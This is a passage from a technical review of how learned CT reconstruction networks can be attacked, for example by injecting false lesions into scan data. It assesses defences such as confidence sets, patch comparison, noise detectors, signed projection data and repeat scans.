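P selects the views that the scanner measured. R is a learned penalty for unlikely images, and Q is a learned penalty for unlikely sinograms. In each round the network computes an update, and the algorithm accepts it only if the sum falls enough. Otherwise the algorithm takes a simpler step, shortening it until the sum falls.

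The researchers prove that a sequence of these rounds leads to stationary points, which are, roughly, images that no small adjustment would improve. This guarantee comes with no visible loss of accuracy. From 64 views, the network reached 44.6 decibels on simulated patient slices, compared with 27.2 for FBP and 43.0 for the best rival network.

The argument that convergence implies stability is much weaker. The network that chose between (5, 5) and (6, 4) also converges at once, yet a tiny change in the readings can flip its answer. The sum above may have several stationary points, and the proof does not rule out a small change moving the result from one to another. The proof also applies to rounds that continue indefinitely, while the practical network stops after 15.

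LAMA-Net did well in the test with inserted text and in tests with random noise, but the researchers did not search for a harmful change. Their definition of stability also requires the algorithm to recover added structures (their example is a tumour). This requirement is right for diagnosis, but it also means that LAMA-Net, like ACID, should faithfully reproduce a lesion that an attacker has written into the data. If the lesion were missing from ACID's image, it would appear in the residual, and the loop would keep adding it to the image until the image agreed with the data.

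### Checks on the finished image

A warning check is meant to identify images that doctors should not trust, without changing the algorithm. False lesions from the targeted attacks on chest slices easily passed the most obvious check, which compares an image's projections with the measured data.

#### Confidence sets

Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, give this comparison a precise threshold. For a candidate image x, they calculate L(x), the negative logarithm of the probability of the measured photon counts if x were the true object. The confidence set contains all images for which

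L(x) ≤ β + log(1/α)

where α is the accepted risk of leaving out the true image, for example 0.05. The threshold β comes from the scan itself. Before each new view, a reconstruction from the earlier views predicts its photon counts, and β adds up the penalties for poor predictions. A more accurate reconstruction method therefore gives a smaller, more useful set.

The true image is guaranteed to stay in the set throughout the scan with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Gätzner and Kirschner checked this on simulated scans of lungs, computer chips and composite materials, using 100 images of each kind and ten noise samples per image. With every method, the true image left the set in no more than 5 per cent of cases. Among images from a diffusion model, those inside the set had significantly higher PSNR than those outside it.

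These were the model's ordinary errors, but an attack violates the guarantee's main assumption, that the counts come from the true object. After an attacker adds a lesion's projection, the counts look like those from a patient with the lesion. The guarantee then applies to the false image, and the set may exclude the true one.

The check could in principle catch a lesion that an instability created, but a single lesion may be too small a discrepancy to detect. The 10 mm example lesion has a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 with 1,000 views, so wrongly including it raises L(x) by about 13²/2, or 85, on average. For images of computer chips at the highest dose, the best method's threshold was about 44,000 above the true image's score. With a margin that large, the set would contain both the image with the lesion and the one without it. The margin shrinks at lower doses, but so does the lesion's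 effect on the score. The set was better at excluding large errors, such as an image rotated by one degree.

#### Patch-by-patch comparison with a reference

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration look for errors in small areas instead. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, in which a window moves across a reconstruction and a trusted reference image of the same slice. At each position, the program separates both patches into coarse, medium and fine detail and measures how well they agree at each level. It marks a patch as suspicious if the two stop agreeing at too coarse a level. The researchers set this limit using hallucinations they had identified in five images in consultation with a medical officer.

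They tested the method on networks that sharpen CT images after a fourfold loss of resolution. The test set had 188 slices from one patient, or 12,032 patches:

| Network | Test images | Patches marked | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | Smooth, as in training | 451 (3.7%) | 36.7 |
| SRGAN | Sharper than in training | 787 (6.5%) | 33.7 |
| SR-WGAN | Smooth | 502 (4.2%) | 39.9 |
| SR-WGAN | Sharper | 901 (7.5%) | 36.1 |

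SR-WGAN had the higher PSNR but also more suspicious patches. In one marked area, SRGAN turned fat into what looked like air. This could mislead a radiologist, because air in the wrong place can be a sign of serious disease.

The method marks smoothing and missing detail as well as false structures. Kc and colleagues also report false alarms and misses, and the method caught some of the missed structures only in neighbouring slices. The results depend heavily on the settings. In a reconstruction from 36 views, the method marked nothing at first. With smaller patches and a stricter limit, it marked several areas, and comparison with the reference confirmed bowel abnormalities and false dark bands. The five images used to set the limit for the sharpening test came from the same patient as the test slices, so performance on other patients is uncertain.

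The method needs a reference image, which restricts it to laboratories. A hospital with a trustworthy image of the same slice could diagnose from that image. If the hospital instead computed the reference from the same altered data, an added lesion would appear in both images and the patches would match. A manufacturer, however, could attack its own algorithm, use the unaltered scan as the reference and count the false structures. Kc and colleagues tested only errors that arose without an attacker, but the method could also be used this way.

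#### A second algorithm

A hospital can reconstruct the same data with a second method and compare the two images. In the MRI experiment of Buğday and colleagues, whole-image scores comparing a network's reconstruction with a total variation (TV) reconstruction did not separate attacked scans from clean ones. Comparing small patches might work better.

In CT, FBP would be a natural second algorithm for comparison. It is linear, so a weak pattern in the data stays weak in the image unless FBP amplifies it. When Gandikota and colleagues attacked learned primal-dual, FBP's image from the same data was damaged far less, so comparing the two images would have exposed the attack. But changes computed for FBP also damaged the networks' images, and an attacker who knows about the comparison can search for a change that affects both algorithms in the same way. The comparison would also miss a lesion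 whose projection was added to the data, because the lesion would appear in both images.

A more specific test would check whether the data contain enough signal for the lesion in the image. A program could remove the suspected lesion from the image, calculate the projections of what remains, subtract them from the measured data, and look for the lesion's projection in the difference. With 1,000 views, a real 10 mm lesion should give a signal of about 13 times the noise. If an unstable network produced the whole lesion from a change in the data only half as large, the signal would be about 6.5 times the noise, and the shortfall would be obvious. With 60 views, the figures would be about 3 and 1.5, too close to tell apart. None of the studies described here tried this, and in practice errors in the surrounding image would make the result less clear.

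#### Detectors for diagnostic software

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It describes a detector for attacks on radiology classifiers. The detector adds slight random noise to a finished image and runs the classifier again. The noise barely changes the prediction for an ordinary image, but in an attacked image it disrupts the precise pattern the attack depends on, so the prediction moves back towards the original answer. The detector raises an alarm if the shift exceeds twice the standard deviation seen in clean images.

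Across three classifiers, four standard attacks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the detector caught 94.8 per cent of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 3.0 per cent of clean images. The weakest result was 81.7 per cent, for one attack on retinal images. If one scan in 10,000 were attacked, a hospital would get about 300 false alarms for every attack caught.

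The same idea could apply to CT reconstruction, by adding noise to the sinogram and reconstructing again, but there is reason to doubt it would work. Gottschling and colleagues found that random noise did not reliably remove the artefacts from attacked MRI data. A visible false lesion also need not be as fragile as a classifier's error. If the data contain its full projection, it would respond to added noise exactly as a real lesion does.

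### Which defences faced an attack

Of the methods above, only ACID faced a deliberate attack in a CT test:

| Method | CT test? | Deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Raj and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Distributionally robust training | Yes, with real measurements | No, random noise |
| ADMM-DAD (Kouni) | No | Yes |
| ACID (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, two original images | Yes, on the whole loop |
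| *LAMA-Net* | Yes, simulated | No, inserted text and random noise |
| Confidence sets (Gätzner and Kirschner) | Yes, simulated | No |
| Patch comparison (Kc and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Second algorithm (Buğday and colleagues) | No, MRI | Yes |
| Noise detector (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska) | No | Yes, on classifiers |

None of these tests placed a believable lesion in a CT image and asked whether the defence could stop it.

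### Protecting the measurements

None of these methods detects an added lesion projection, because the altered data match those of a patient who has the lesion. A careless attacker might get the scanner's geometry or noise slightly wrong, but a hospital can't rely on that. Showing that the data were changed, or that the patient doesn't have the lesion, requires evidence from outside the altered data.

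A digital signature could show that the projection readings had changed. Electronics in the gantry would calculate a hash of the readings, a short code that changes completely if even one reading changes, and sign it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Before reconstruction, another computer would recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike the statistical checks, this check needs no threshold. It would detect a change far below the noise as reliably as a large one, whether the change contains a full lesion projection or exploits an instability.

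The signature has to cover the patient's identity, the time and the number of each view, as well as the readings. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute properly signed data from someone else or reorder the views. The calibration tables need signatures too, because the scanner uses them to turn readings into line integrals.

Hashing speed should not be a serious obstacle. A scanner with 64 rows of 900 detector cells and 1,000 views per rotation produces about 115 megabytes per rotation, at two bytes per reading. Modern processors with hardware support can hash more than a gigabyte per second.

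A signature protects the data only after the gantry has signed them. A supplier who controls the gantry's software could alter the readings before signing, and an insider with the key could sign false ones. An attacker who controls the reconstruction computer could switch off the signature check, or edit the image after the data pass it. A separate computer should therefore do the checking, and the finished images need their own signatures. No published study appears to have tested signed projections on a hospital CT scanner.

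A failed signature check shows that someone changed the data, but does not recover the original. If the gantry also sent its readings directly to storage that the reconstruction computer could not overwrite, staff could compare the two versions and reconstruct the original on another machine. They could also detect edits to the image itself by comparing it with this second reconstruction, provided they allowed for harmless differences such as the small shifts that offline software can cause.

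Hospitals usually discard projection data soon after a scan, so they would have to start keeping a copy. They could keep it only until doctors had decided on treatment, and retrieve it only when a new finding was about to lead to a biopsy or surgery. They would also need the manufacturer's help, because the formats are proprietary.

Neither measure helps when genuine data produce a false structure. A signature confirms only that the readings are the ones the gantry signed, and a noisy or unstable reconstruction can still produce a false lesion from them. Hospitals therefore need stable reconstruction algorithms as well as secure data.

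Repeating the scan tests whether the lesion is in the patient, so it works against both kinds of attack. It needs no new equipment, and the second scan can be limited to a few centimetres around the suspected lesion. If it covers 5 cm of the chest instead of 30 cm, the extra dose is roughly a sixth of the original dose.

Even when there is no attacker, a repeat scan on the same scanner may not expose a false structure. If the structure comes from the patient's anatomy and the missing measurements, a learned reconstruction algorithm may add it again. The new scan should therefore use more views or a different reconstruction method.
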